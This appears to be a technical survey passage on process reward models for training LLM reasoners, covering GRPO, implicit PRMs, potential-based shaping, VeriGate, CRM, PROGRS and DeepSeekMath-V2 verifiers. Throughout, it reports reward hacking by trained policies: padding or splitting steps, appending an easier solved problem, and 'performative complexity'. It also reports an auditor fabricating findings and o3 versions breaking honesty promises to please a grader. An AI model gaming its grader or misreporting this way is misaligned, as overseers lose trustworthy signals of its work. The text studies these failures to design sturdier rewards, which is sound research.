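A PRM that predicts success, such as Skywork, gives less reward to an opening line, because the line brings a hard problem no closer to a solution. To get a high reward from Skywork, the policy had to write steps that seemed likely to lead to a right answer. It wrote elaborate but flawed reasoning, which Tiwari and colleagues call "performative complexity".

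They suggest combining PRMs that have complementary strengths, such as one that forecasts whether a solution will succeed and one that checks it for errors. If the reward were the lower of the two scores, an empty sentence would score well only if the forecast were good, and an elaborate solution would score well only if it had no visible errors. But they didn't train a policy on such a reward, and a policy might find text that both PRMs overrate.

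### How much of the reward came from style

To find out what the Skywork PRM had been rewarding, the researchers had the trained policy attempt problems from the 2025 AIME, reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics, and scored them again. The starting policy averaged 0.246. The trained policy averaged 0.641, but only 0.472 after rewording. The share of the gain that disappeared is

$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 0.43$$

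Tiwari and colleagues attribute this 43% to style and the remaining 57% to content. Content here covers anything that survives rewording, including the number of steps and a complicated-looking approach. Accuracy on the training problems stayed close to zero, so almost none of the gain in reward reflected more correct answers.

Rewording the starting policy's solutions too would have helped, because rewording can lower a score for reasons unrelated to training. The earlier test gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Rewording ordinary solutions lowered the larger Skywork PRM's scores by 0.02 on average, so a developer who had run only that test would have concluded that style hardly mattered. Rewording the trained policy's solutions lowered the smaller PRM's scores by 0.169, about eight times as much. The difference in size between the PRMs may explain part of this gap, but the gap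 is also what one would expect if training had moved the policy towards text where the PRM depends much more on wording.

These runs are good evidence that reward can rise without accuracy rising, but weaker evidence about what a PRM does to a capable policy. The policy was small and the problems were very hard for it, so it wrote few correct solutions for training to reinforce. When every sampled solution is wrong, even an accurate PRM can only favor the better wrong ones. A reward based on checking final answers might also have taught the policy very little, but the experiment had no such run for comparison.

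The runs also gave each solution a single grade, so they didn't test credit for individual steps. PURE trained 7-billion-parameter policies on problems they could often solve. With rewards from a PRM alone, training lasted more than 200 training steps before it failed in much the same way.

### A judge without answers that beat the answer check

Rahman and colleagues got a much better result from a generative PRM, the one trained on majority votes over a judge's repeated verdicts. They first fine-tuned their policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on solutions to 113,000 problems so that it would mark its steps and final answer clearly. They then trained it with GRPO on 17,000 other problems, sampling 16 solutions to each. The 14-billion-parameter PRM, which was not given the known answers, judged every step and then gave a yes or no verdict on the whole solution. Each solution received a reward of 1 for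 a yes and 0 for a no.

The table gives the average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, first when the policy always chose the most likely next token and then over 16 sampled solutions per problem:

| Reward | Most likely token (%) | 16 samples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (after fine-tuning) | 34.5 | 34.6 |
| Answer check | 43.9 | 41.4 |
| PRM that gives verdicts only | 44.1 | 40.3 |
| PRM that explains each verdict | 47.4 | 45.2 |

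The PRM with explanations beat the answer check on all six benchmarks by both measures. The 16-sample figures are more convincing, because the gap in the first column is only one problem on each AIME.

It is surprising that a learned judge would do better than a check against the known answers. The policy receives only a yes or no for each solution, as it would from an answer check, and not the written explanations that Rahman and colleagues say give richer feedback. The benefit must therefore come from which solutions pass. Perhaps the PRM rejects some solutions that the answer check would reinforce because they reach the right answer through bad working, such as squaring 2 by doubling it.

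In a comparison run, rewarding solutions at random left accuracy at its starting level, so the policy didn't improve merely because it was training. The PRM's verdicts also held up better as a reward than the policy's own consensus. A run that rewarded whichever answer was most common among the 16 solutions kept pace with the answer check at first, but collapsed after 150 steps, when the policy learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

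Choosing between the two PRMs by their ProcessBench F1 would have selected the worse one for training. The version without explanations has a slightly higher F1, but the policy trained with the version that includes explanations scored 3.3 points higher.

A correct verdict can come with an unsound explanation. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took judges that choose the better of two responses and compared their reasons with people's. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly, its critique was flawed 26% of the time. With only two options, a judge can be right by luck. The same team found that right answers to mathematics problems seldom came from invalid reasoning, because there are so many possible wrong answers. A PRM that ends with yes or no also deals with mathematics, but its verdict has only two possible values, so it can still be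 right by luck.

### Solving a different problem

The successful runs depended on strict format rules. A solution could earn a reward only if it had exactly one marked answer, one boxed expression and nothing after the answer. Without these rules, the reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps with both kinds of PRM, while accuracy on competition problems fell to nearly zero.

The policy had learned to attempt its problem and then add a second one that it could solve. In one example, the problem asks how many minutes Aya's 9-kilometer walk takes at a certain speed, including a coffee stop. The right answer is 204. The policy answers 2.5, then correctly multiplies a small matrix by −1/2, and the judge gives the whole response a reward of 1.0. The judge is rewarding correct mathematics that doesn't answer the question asked, which is the weakness Tiwari and colleagues tested by swapping questions.

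A trick like this can spread quickly under GRPO. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to predict how common a behavior will become. If the behavior appears in a fraction $p$ of solutions and has an average advantage of $\bar A$, each batch raises its log-weight by

$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta \, p \, \bar A$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training recipe. Suppose one of 16 solutions appends a solved problem and earns 1 while the other 15 earn 0. Its advantage is $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, so $p\bar A$ is 0.24. Once half the solutions use the trick, its advantage has fallen to 1, but $p\bar A$ has risen to 0.5. The trick therefore spreads about twice as fast, until so many solutions use it that there is little left to compare it with. A rare trick mainly has to turn up in the first place.

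An outcome reward model trained on the same kind of labels lasted longer without the format rules. Its reward rose smoothly until about step 400, then the policy suddenly collapsed. Someone who stopped the run at step 300 could have concluded that the reward was safe.

With the format rules, appending no longer raises the reward, but the rules don't make the judge check which problem a solution answers. A policy could in principle still skip its problem and solve an easier one inside the single permitted answer. Accuracy rose in the runs with format rules, so this evidently didn't become the main strategy. Accuracy, measured against known answers, also exposed the original trick. Without those answers, a developer would have seen only a perfect reward. Rahman and colleagues hope to use their method on tasks that lack known answers, but they tested it only on mathematics.

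### Splitting and merging steps

The run that reached 47.4% gave every token in a solution the same advantage, based only on the PRM's final verdict. It shows that a learned judge can replace an answer check in mathematics, at least at this scale, but it doesn't show that step scores make good rewards. The PRM's judgments on individual steps mattered only because they came before the verdict and could influence it.

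Another comparison suggests that most of the improvement came from the written reasons. When the reward was the reward model's final verdict, average accuracy on three of the benchmarks was 33.5% if the reward model wrote only the verdict, 34.0% if it also judged each step, and 41.1% if it also explained those judgments. (These averages aren't comparable with the 47.4%, which covers six benchmarks.)

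Rahman and colleagues also tried three rewards that use the step judgments directly. The simplest adds the share of steps that the PRM accepts. If it accepts $k$ of $n$ steps and $y$ is 1 for a final yes and 0 for a no, the reward is

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

The policy learned to split its work into more steps. In a failed solution with five steps, one of them wrong, the first term is 0.32. Splitting each of the four good steps into four makes the wrong step one of 17 and raises that term to 0.38. The difference is small, but GRPO amplifies it by scoring solutions relative to one another. If all the solutions in a group fail, half earning 0.32 and half 0.38, the split ones get an advantage of +1 and the others −1.

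One problem asks for the sum of all bases $b > 9$ in which $17_b$ divides $97_b$. At training step 80, the policy solved it in 19 steps. By training step 270 it used 39, including one noting that $17_b$ is a number in base $b$ and another noting the same about $97_b$. Both solutions reach the right answer, 70, so splitting the solution into more steps did no harm in this case. But of the four rewards tested with this PRM, the one that counted accepted steps led to the lowest accuracy.

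A second rule, taken from an earlier system called TANGO, had the opposite effect. It gives each step $+1/K$ if it is right and $-1/K$ if it is wrong, where $K$ is the number of steps in the solution. It then standardizes these rewards over all the steps in the group and adds them up from each step to the end. This sum gets a weight of 0.2, and the advantage from the final verdict gets a weight of 0.8. Because of the division by $K$, the raw rewards of any fully correct solution add up to 1 whatever its length, but standardizing them makes length matter again.

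Suppose a group contains two correct solutions, one written as a single step and the other as ten. The single step earns 1 and each of the ten earns 0.1, so the mean over all 11 steps is 0.18 and the standard deviation is 0.26:

| | Written as one step | Written as ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reward per step | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Standardized reward per step | +3.16 | −0.32 |
| Sum from the first step onward | +3.16 | −3.16 |
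| Advantage of the first step, after weighting | +0.63 | −0.63 |

Both solutions are right, so the verdict does not favor either one. Training therefore discourages the policy from showing its steps, and the policy learned to put entire solutions into one step. The PRM usually accepted the first part of such a step, so the policy kept its reward.

The third rule, Selective Advantage, starts with the advantage from the final verdict and sets it to zero wherever it conflicts with the judgment on a step. The policy gets no credit for a false step in a passing solution and no penalty for a sound step in a failing one. Summed returns, by contrast, can penalize good steps for later mistakes. But Selective Advantage doesn't discourage false steps in passing solutions.

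Selective Advantage was vulnerable to splitting too. As solutions grew longer, the PRM had trouble judging them and marked few steps as wrong. With so few disagreements to act on, the rule had almost no effect, and the solutions kept getting longer.

Rahman and colleagues name step penalties as the remedy for both splitting under Selective Advantage and merging under the TANGO rule, but their paper gives no formula for them. On the same three benchmarks, Selective Advantage reached 44.0%, the TANGO rule 41.2% and the final verdict alone 41.1%. The lead of about 3 points is modest, but it is the best evidence in these experiments that step judgments help. It also depends on the step penalties, which another team would have to design for itself.

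### Training that favors pleasing the grader

Learned judges reward unsupported claims outside mathematics too. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained an auditor, a model that questions other models to find hidden behaviors. They first rewarded each investigation separately, and the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to present conclusions it hadn't established. Rewards from a judge that compared two investigations of the same model were more reliable.

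A policy can find exploits like these without any knowledge that a grader exists. It can produce text by chance that the grader scores too highly, and training then makes that text more common. A capable model could also work out what its grader rewards and aim for that directly, which researchers call *reward-seeking*. This is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a model that aims to do the task properly act alike whenever the grader rewards good work.

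Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models follow what they believe their grader rewards. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. If a model follows its grader, the two copies should behave differently.

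| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion (%) | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Later in training | 87 | 9 | 78 |

Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also sided with the grader more often as training went on. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, such as users and developers, the models' sensitivity to it changed little. This suggests that training affected how they treated graders in particular, rather than making them follow all instructions more closely. In a separate test, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat shifted its behavior towards the grader's preference by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the original.

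Such a model is hard to correct. Højmark and colleagues point out that further training may only change its predictions about what the grader rewards. A model that already predicts this well earns full reward, so training has nothing to penalize.

Researchers are also trying to explain why reward-seeking would spread. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. In a toy model from *Physics of RL*, training on a varied enough set of tasks can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

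None of this work trained a policy on a PRM's step scores, so it is evidence about graders in general. The effect also did not replicate when vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, ran the same kind of test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on verifiable rewards.

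## Tying step rewards to answers that can be checked

The policies that learned to write "Thank you." or to add an easy second problem earned high rewards for responses that would have failed a check against a known answer. When developers have known answers, they can include that check in the reward so that a wrong step score does less harm. PURE did this for a tenth of its problems, with mixed results. Other designs use the answer to every problem to limit how much the step scores can change the policy.

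### Step rewards that cancel

*Reward shaping* means adding extra rewards to guide a learner towards a reward it would seldom reach by chance. In an early failure, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles around the starting point (retold in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

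Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. It uses a *potential* $\Phi$, which can be any function that gives each situation a number. Moving from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ earns

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

For a written solution, situation $s_t$ is the problem plus the first $t$ steps. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 1, the extra rewards for a solution of $T$ steps add up to

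$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\Phi(s_t)-\Phi(s_{t-1})\big] = \Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The starting potential depends only on the problem, and the theorem requires the potential to be zero once the solution ends. Every solution to a problem therefore gets the same extra total, and only the answer check can make one worth more than another.

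Suppose the potential estimates the chance of success and starts at 0.3. In one solution it rises to 0.5, drops to 0.1 and ends at zero, so the rewards are +0.2, −0.4 and −0.1. In another it rises to 0.6, then 0.9, and ends at zero, so the rewards are +0.3, +0.3 and −0.9. Both sets of rewards add up to −0.3. From any step onward, the shaping rewards add up to minus the potential of the text already written, which the policy can no longer change. The potential therefore works like a baseline. A good one reduces noise and speeds up learning, while a bad one slows learning but can't give a wrong answer a higher total reward than a right one. Ng and colleagues also proved that adding any other kind of reward may cause a worse policy to receive the most reward, unless the environment has special properties.

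Raw PRM scores don't have this form, which is why a policy can gain by padding when training adds them up. Forbes and colleagues make them cancel by subtracting the solution's own mean score $\bar F$ from each step's score:

$$F'_t = F_t - \bar F, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} F'_t = \sum_{t=1}^{T} F_t - T\bar F = 0$$

They call this a version of Generalized Reward Matching (GRM). In the five-step example, the scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6 become shaped rewards of +0.26, +0.26, −0.44, −0.04 and −0.04. Adding five restatements changes the individual rewards, but they still sum to zero.

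Their other method, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), changes the PRM's rewards only where they would put a wrong solution ahead of a right one. If the reference solution earns 6 from the PRM and 1 for its right answer, for a total of 7, ADOPS raises every other right solution to at least 7 and caps every wrong one just below 7.

Forbes and colleagues checked both methods on VersaPRM, a dataset of about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 exam questions from many subjects, in which every line has a label of +1 or −1. For each question, they found the solutions with the highest total reward and compared them with the solutions that had right answers. The table gives shares of all solutions:

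| Reward | Right and ranked top (%) | Right but not top (%) | Wrong but ranked top (%) | Wrong and not top (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer plus raw labels | 7.4 | 44.8 | 3.2 | 44.6 |
| Delta | 51.6 | 0.6 | 13.5 | 34.2 |
| GRM | 52.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.8 |
| ADOPS | 52.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.8 |

Much of the 44.8% may reflect a preference for length rather than for wrong answers, because a reward that adds up the labels ranks a short right solution below a longer right one. But about 30% of the top-ranked solutions were wrong (3.2 out of 10.6), which is a real incentive for reward hacking. Delta still fails because its total equals the first step's score, so a wrong solution with a good first step totals 1 and a right one with a poor first step totals 0.

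The zeros for GRM follow from the algebra, since its step rewards cancel out for any set of labels. The test used only stored labels, and no policy was trained on any of these rewards.

GRM's guarantee applies to the total reward for a whole solution, and training could also break it. Many methods credit each step only with the rewards that come after it. This works only if later steps can't change earlier rewards, but in GRM every new step moves the mean and so changes them. In the padded five-step example, the mean is 0.77 and each restatement earns +0.13, so the first restatement has a return of +0.65 and training would encourage it. Crediting every step with the full total would remove this incentive, but the step scores would then cancel completely and the policy would learn nothing from them. A potential avoids both problems because each reward depends only on the text before and after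 one step.

### A step scorer trained on answers alone

Step rewards can also come from a scorer that learns only from final answers. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024), the scorer is a language model, $\pi_\phi$, that starts as a copy of a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Its score for a whole solution is

$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \sum_{t}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

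where $\beta$ sets the scale. Training uses the usual cross-entropy loss on $\sigma(r(y))$, with one label per solution for whether its answer is right.

A solution's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm splits into one term per token. Each term can serve as that token's reward, and a step's reward is the sum over its tokens. With $\beta = 0.05$, a step of three tokens, each twice as likely under the scorer as under the reference model, earns $3 \times 0.05 \times \ln 2$, or about 0.10. Yuan and colleagues call the scorer an *implicit PRM* because it provides step rewards without being trained on step labels.

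The sum of the rewards up to step $t$ has a precise meaning:

$$q_t = \beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\,\middle|\,y_{\le t}\right]$$

This is because $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the complete solution. Averaging it over the reference model's continuations leaves the ratio for the part already written, since the scorer's probabilities for all possible continuations sum to one. So $q_t$ is a kind of average of the final scores that continuations would get, weighted towards the highest. It lies between the plain average and the maximum, which correspond to soft and hard Monte Carlo labels, and computing it requires no sampled continuations. But the formula holds for any two language models, trained or not, so it guarantees only that the partial scores agree with the scorer's score for the whole solution, not that this score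 is right.

Yuan and colleagues found that their implicit PRM beat their own version of Math-Shepherd in best-of-N, and that adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the training didn't help. Collecting those labels alone took about 39 times as much computing as training an outcome reward model. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) reported a much less favorable result for implicit PRMs when the scores had to guide a search step by step. On 500 MATH problems with 100 samples each, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 52.6% with an implicit PRM and 60.1% with an ordinary PRM trained on the same data. The gap is large, although Zhang, Shan and colleagues were testing a rival method.

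Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, built a training method, PRIME, on this scorer. Because it needs only answer labels, it can keep learning while the policy trains. As the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes it, each round works as follows:

1. The policy writes several solutions to each problem.
2. The implicit PRM gives every token a reward, and the answer check marks each solution right or wrong.
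3. PRIME keeps only the problems with a mix of right and wrong solutions.
4. The PRM trains on those solutions, with the answer check's marks as labels.
5. The policy trains on the token rewards and the answer check together, comparing each solution with the others for the same problem.

Updating the scorer during reinforcement training helps keep it trustworthy, because it is trained on the text the policy produces while optimizing against it. If the policy finds a phrase that the scorer overrates and the phrase starts appearing in wrong solutions, the next update lowers the phrase's score. When Cui and colleagues froze the scorer, it gradually lost accuracy as the policy trained against it, while the updated scorer stayed more accurate throughout. Accuracy here measures how well the scorer distinguishes right solutions from wrong ones, so it doesn't show whether the credit goes to the right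 steps.

PRIME raised the average accuracy of a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model by 15.1% across several benchmarks. Cui and colleagues report that the resulting model beat Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on seven benchmarks with a tenth as much training data. Those gains include the effect of the answer check. In a comparison by Zhang, Shan and colleagues, PRIME averaged 44.5% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.7% for training with the answer check alone.

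Frozen scorers have done better than PRIME when they started with better step labels. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) drew token rewards from an existing PRM trained to judge steps, and outperformed PRIME from the same starting model and training data. According to the paper, this is because the quality of PRIME's credit depends on how well its scorer learns during the run. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports that token-level implicit rewards are noisy and often generalize poorly beyond their training data, because one answer has to provide labels for hundreds of tokens.

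### Using the PRM only when every attempt fails

PRIME discards problems that the policy never solves, even though an answer check gives no useful signal on them and step scores might help most there. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) instead uses the PRM only when all eight solutions in a group are wrong. If the group contains both right and wrong answers, the method is ordinary GRPO. If all eight are right, the policy gets no reward signal from that group.

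Models often fail every attempt at a problem. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct failed every attempt on 45.6% of MATH problems before training and on 39.9% after a full pass through the data. On a harder training set, the share fell only from 82.9% to 78.2%.

When the PRM takes over, VeriGate adds up the PRM's scores from each step on, then standardizes these returns across the group to get the advantages. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the advantages don't change if a policy's new habit multiplies every return in a group by the same positive number or adds the same constant to each. They present this as protection against reward hacking, but it covers very little. If a confident tone raises every step's score by 0.1, a step with nine steps after it gains 1.0 in return and the last step gains 0.1, so the change isn't uniform. The proof also doesn't cover padding that appears in only some of the solutions.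 Summing before standardizing also favors early steps, regardless of their content.

The table gives unweighted averages over six benchmarks for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. "Product reward" means the policy's training reward was the product of the PRM's step scores.

| Reward | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer check, standard GRPO | 24.8 |
| Answer check, Dr. GRPO (a corrected version of GRPO) | 26.6 |
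| Product reward on every problem | 10.0 |
| Product reward only when all attempts fail | 26.7 |
| VeriGate's step returns on every problem | 21.7 |
| VeriGate | 27.8 |

Using the PRM only on groups where every answer is wrong matters far more than how its scores are converted into advantages. This restriction alone raises the result with the crude product reward from 10.0% to 26.7%, about one percentage point below the full method. The paper's headline gain of 20% for this model is an average of relative improvements. VeriGate's absolute gain over standard GRPO was 3.0 percentage points, and more than two thirds of that came from one benchmark, AMC. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, the gain was 1.6 points.

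An experiment with two PRMs gives better evidence that VeriGate reduces reward hacking. Agrawal and colleagues trained policies with the Qwen PRM, then scored their solutions with both that PRM and Math-Shepherd. The policy trained on the product reward averaged 0.51 from the Qwen PRM and 0.03 from Math-Shepherd, while the policy trained with VeriGate averaged 0.20 and 0.14. Both policies got under 2% of the answers right. The product reward had clearly trained its policy to score well on one particular PRM. VeriGate's higher score from Math-Shepherd may reflect better reasoning, but with accuracy that low, it could also reflect text that both PRMs overrate.

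The restriction protects training on problems the policy can sometimes solve. On the others, which are the hard problems where PRMs are least accurate, the PRM alone determines the training signal, and every solution with a positive advantage is wrong. These runs also had no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

### Fitting the step scores to the outcome

Zhang, Shan and colleagues build the answer into the scorer instead. Their Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM) predicts $h_t$, the probability that step $t$ puts a right answer out of reach, given that the steps before it didn't. The chance that a right answer is still reachable after $t$ steps, and the reward for step $t$, are

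$$S_t = \prod_{k=1}^{t}(1-h_k), \qquad r_t = \log(1-h_t) = \log S_t - \log S_{t-1}$$

The rewards for a finished solution therefore add up to $\log S_T$, the logarithm of its estimated chance of being right. Training pushes $S_T$ up for solutions with right answers and down for the others, and teaches the scorer to locate the first bad step in each wrong solution. The scorer's pick from 128 solutions was right on 38.2% of MATH problems without these first-error labels, 47.6% when a tenth of the wrong solutions had them, and 56.6% when all did. Yuan and colleagues had found that step labels added nothing to their implicit PRM, so the value of such labels seems to depend on how a scorer uses them.

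Zhang, Shan and colleagues derive the reward from potential-based shaping, with $\log S_t$ as the potential. The shaping theorem requires the final potential to be zero, but here it is $\log S_T$. CRM therefore divides a learned guess about the answer among the steps, and a policy could still exploit that guess. CRM does remove the incentive to pad, because no step's reward is above zero. If the scores in the five-step example are the values of $1-h_t$, the total reward is −2.84. Adding five restatements scored 0.9 each lowers the total to −3.37, while repairing step 3 raises it to −1.34. Stopping after two good steps would give −0.21, so the scorer has to detect unfinished answers.

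CRM worked well in training without an answer check. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 57,000 problems with several rewards. With an ordinary PRM trained on the same data, the policy's reward rose sharply while its text became almost entirely repetitive and its accuracy fell. The CRM run stayed stable and averaged 48.5% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.7% for the run rewarded by checking answers. Two thirds of that lead comes from six more problems solved on two 30-problem competitions, so it is weak evidence that CRM is better than checking answers. But the result is good evidence that a frozen scorer can come close to matching answer checks, at least in runs of this length.

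Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, keep an existing PRM and change how its scores enter the advantage. In their method, PROGRS, each solution gets a single PRM score $S_i$, averaged over windows of three steps and lowered where the step scores jump around. A solution with a right answer keeps its score. For a solution with a wrong answer, PROGRS subtracts the mean score $\mu$ of all the wrong solutions to that problem:

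$$A_i = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + \lambda\,\tilde S_i, \qquad \tilde S_i = \begin{cases} S_i & \text{if the answer is right}\\ S_i-\mu & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the PRM. One problem asks for the maximum of $\frac{wx+xy+yz}{w^2+x^2+y^2+z^2}$ over positive numbers. A policy assumes that all four are equal and gets 3/4, but the maximum is $(1+\sqrt5)/4$, or about 0.81. The argument is tidy and the PRM gives it 0.736. The wrong solutions average 0.643, so its bonus shrinks to 0.093.

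This centering changes the average update, because the mean covers only the wrong solutions. The average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$ over all solutions, with right ones counted as zero, is the gradient of the probability of a wrong answer. A raw bonus averaging 0.643 would therefore push the policy towards wrong answers in general, and centering removes that push. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that centering only reduces noise and leaves the average update unchanged, which would be true if the mean covered all solutions.

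With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and eight attempts per problem, PROGRS averaged 35.6% on six benchmarks, while DAPO, a variant of GRPO that used only the answer check, averaged 30.7%. Removing the centering lowered PROGRS's average to 32.2%, and removing the penalty for jumpy scores lowered it to 32.5%, so the two parts seem to matter about equally. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the benefit was much less clear. PROGRS beat the better of two DAPO runs on three benchmarks and lost on three, including AMC 2023, where it scored 57.0% to DAPO's 66.0%.

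### How much the step scores add

The table compares each method with the same paper's best run using only an answer check. All figures are unweighted averages over six benchmarks. The benchmarks and training data differ between papers, so only comparisons within a row are fair. The PRIME figures come from the CRM paper.

| Method | Size of policy | Answer check alone (%) | With step rewards too (%) |
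|---|---|---|---|
| VeriGate | 1.5 billion | 26.6 | 27.8 |
| VeriGate | 7 billion | 42.0 | 43.6 |
| PRIME | 7 billion | 43.7 | 44.5 |
| CRM | 7 billion | 43.7 | 49.7 |
| PROGRS | 1.5 billion | 31.5 | 35.6 |
| PROGRS | 7 billion | 42.6 | 42.1 |

Most of the gains are a few points or less. A learned scorer's errors could be hiding a larger benefit, so it helps to ask what accurate step rewards would do. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, tried this without a PRM. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO on GSM8K, whose solutions list every calculation, and rewarded the share of the policy's steps that matched a reference calculation. A solution more than 1.5 times as long as the reference lost some reward. Mixing this step reward with an answer check in different proportions gave these results on the 1,319 test problems:

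| Weight on steps | Weight on the answer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 53.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 63.7 |

The ten-point gain is much larger than the gains from most of the learned scorers. But unlike a PRM, the step reward drew on a full worked solution to every problem and effectively checked the final answer too, since the last calculation in the reference solution usually produces it. Each figure comes from a single run, and the dip at a weight of 0.1 suggests that chance can move the results by several points.

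Accurate step rewards didn't reliably produce sound reasoning. On a sample of 45 problems, only 22% of solutions from the policy trained only on step rewards were logically well-formed, compared with 40% for the policy trained on answer rewards and 60% for the policy trained on a mix of the two with a weight of 0.9. The step-reward policy's solutions also differed most from the reference length, by 6.5 steps on average, and sometimes repeated steps. Each matching calculation earned credit, whether or not the argument around it made sense. Palandye and colleagues caution that the sample is small.

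### What a known answer can't correct

An answer check accepts a solution that squares 2 by doubling it, since both give 4, and most of these designs accept it too. When some attempts at a problem are right and others wrong, VeriGate rewards every right answer equally. PRIME trains its scorer on the label "right", so the scorer learns to give such text a high score. CRM defines any solution with a right answer as free of bad steps. Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best under the answer check, even if that policy gets some of its answers by luck. PROGRS can do slightly better because right solutions keep their PRM scores, and one with a visibly false line gets a smaller, though still positive, bonus. Accepting flawed solutions matters most on hard problems, where right answers most often rest on a wrong step.

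All the designs need known answers at some stage. CRM needs them least, because once its scorer has learned from problems with known answers, it can be used to train a policy on problems without them. But CRM's reinforcement learning runs covered only mathematics problems with short final answers, so they don't show whether its scores would stay accurate on proofs or other work without such answers.

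## Checking the step judge when no answer can be checked

A proof has no final answer to match against a key. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that the square of every odd number leaves remainder 1 when divided by 8. Every attempt ends with that statement, whether or not the argument supports it, so the last line doesn't show whether the proof is valid. The reward has to come from a judge that reads the argument, and no answer check limits the damage if the judge is wrong. ScalePRM's judge trained a policy successfully without seeing any answers, but its developers could confirm the success only because they had answers to check against.

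### A verifier, and a judge of its reasons

DeepSeek abandoned PRMs while developing DeepSeek-R1, but in November 2025 it turned to a learned judge for proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the judge, a language model called the *verifier* that reads a proof, lists the flaws it finds and then grades the whole proof. It gives 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a generally sound one with small errors or omitted details, and 0 to one with a fatal error. The verifier examines steps in its written analysis but does not score them, so GRPO reinforces or discourages every line of a proof equally.

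To train the verifier, the team collected 17,503 contest problems, had an earlier model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a random sample. If the mathematicians gave a proof the grade $s$ and the verifier gave it $s'$, the verifier earned

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

as long as its output had the right format.

This reward had a loophole. Suppose a proof by induction has a fatal gap in its last step, and the mathematicians gave it 0. A verifier that finds the gap earns full reward, but so does one that gives the proof 0 because of a mistake it invented in the first line. The second verifier gets the right answer for a wrong reason, like a solver that squares 2 by doubling it.

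Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a *meta-verifier*, a model that reads the proof and the verifier's analysis, then judges whether the reported flaws exist and justify the grade. They trained it on analyses that mathematicians had graded. The verifier's reward became the product $R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$, so inventing a flaw lowered the reward even when the grade was right. On held-out proofs, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades stayed as accurate as before. But those quality scores came from the meta-verifier, which the verifier had been trained to score well with, so some of the gain could be the verifier learning what the meta-verifier tends to accept.

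### Training the proof writer

The team then trained a *generator*, the policy that writes the proofs. The generator also has to analyze and grade its own proof, because it tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. If the verifier gives the proof $s$ and the generator gives it $s'$, the reward for a well-formatted response is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,R_{\text{meta}}$$

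where $R_{\text{meta}}$ is now the quality of the generator's self-analysis. With full marks for that analysis, the formula gives these rewards:

| Proof | Verifier's grade | Generator's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Small flaw, admitted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
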